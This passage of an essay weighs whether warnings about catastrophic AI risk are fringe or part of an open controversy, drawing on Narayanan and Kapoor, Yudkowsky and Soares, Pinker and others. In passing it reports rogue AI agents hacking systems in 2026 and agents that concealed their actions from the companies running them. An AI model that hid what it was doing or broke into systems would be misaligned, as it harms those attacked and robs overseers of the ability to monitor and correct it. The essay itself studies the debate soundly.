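If the warnings aren't fringe science, the obvious alternative is that they belong to an open controversy. That requires opponents who treat each other's work as worth answering, as they clearly do here. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* to rebut six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, and its members have also debated both men.

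Critics have also changed their views in response to evidence. After the summer's hacks, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. But they think events supported their expectation that trouble would come gradually, because the rogue agents attracted attention while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. They now agree with the safety community that new rules are urgent, though they would spend the next dollar on controlling AI systems rather than on improving the systems' goals.

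The public controversy is less orderly. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing sceptic, to a debate for money. Pinker declined, saying that debates are a poor way to find the truth. Alexander replied with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker then published an essay that the magazine *Quillette* estimates takes 52 minutes to read. Neither man works in AI, so the exchange isn't evidence of what the field thinks, but people don't usually write at that length against a claim they consider not worth discussing.

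Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the split over AI is a sign that the field is still at the stage of alchemy. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for their book, they argue that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about what a machine will do. Practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project, they say, would have agreed that a global nuclear war risked catastrophe. A field's immaturity would normally be comforting, because physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter couldn't build a bomb. But engineers can make AI more powerful without understanding it.

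This argument has considerable merit. Engineers don't know in detail how their systems work, and the lack of an accepted view explains why two of the three laureates can disagree so completely with the third. It is also a second reason not to call the warnings fringe, since a position is fringe only if it departs from an accepted view.

The comparison with alchemy undermines confidence on every side, because an alchemist sure that the next experiment would destroy the town would deserve no more trust than one sure it wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain of disaster than Hinton is, and an immature field can't easily support that certainty. They also complain that sceptics dismiss the concerns without much counterargument, which is unfair to LeCun, who has published a design, and to Ng, who has published a calculation.

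Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the comparison with bombs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. The choice of class largely shapes what people expect, since those who start from electricity will expect decades of adjustment rather than the trouble they would expect from a new intelligent species.

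The claim might instead belong with risk assessment under deep uncertainty, where people agree neither on how a system works nor on the odds. An assessor in that position doesn't need to decide whether the warning is true. She has to find out what could go wrong, how bad it would be and which precautions are worth taking anyway. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula:

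risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The exposure is what might be lost, in this case everybody alive and everyone who would have lived later. The vulnerability is how badly the hazard would harm them. Benthall thinks "AI" covers so many things that nobody can put a probability on the hazard, and that people who discuss human extinction ought to be more precise.

An assessor could split "AI" into narrower hazards, such as agents that break into other companies' computers or systems that help to design viruses. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this, and it seems to suit the evidence, since the trouble so far has come from hacking. Someone with Hinton's worries would answer that an AI smarter than its operators could harm them in a way nobody had anticipated, so a government could deal with every hazard it had thought of and still be in danger.

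Of these classes, open controversy best describes how researchers treat the claim, and deep uncertainty best describes the problem governments face. The alchemy comparison helps explain why the controversy has lasted.

### Could flat dismissal become fringe?

The definition of fringe also applies to sceptics. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, responded to the Anthropic employees' posts of September 2026 with *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. His first point was that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI.

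The view that the risk is practically zero isn't fringe today. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks from advanced AI. If only one in eight of them considered the risk practically zero, that would still be more than 5% of all respondents. But the view could quickly become harder to defend if capabilities keep improving, as some narrower dismissals already have. Few people can still claim that AI agents never conceal what they are doing, because several companies have reported agents that did.

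Flat dismissal of the warnings could also become a fringe view and still turn out to be right. Companies might run into an obstacle that most researchers hadn't foreseen, and the few who had predicted it would be vindicated, as Alfred Wegener was. LeCun's position doesn't depend on such an obstacle. He expects superhuman AI to arrive eventually and thinks engineers can make it safe, so he could still disagree with Hinton even if Newport were proved wrong.
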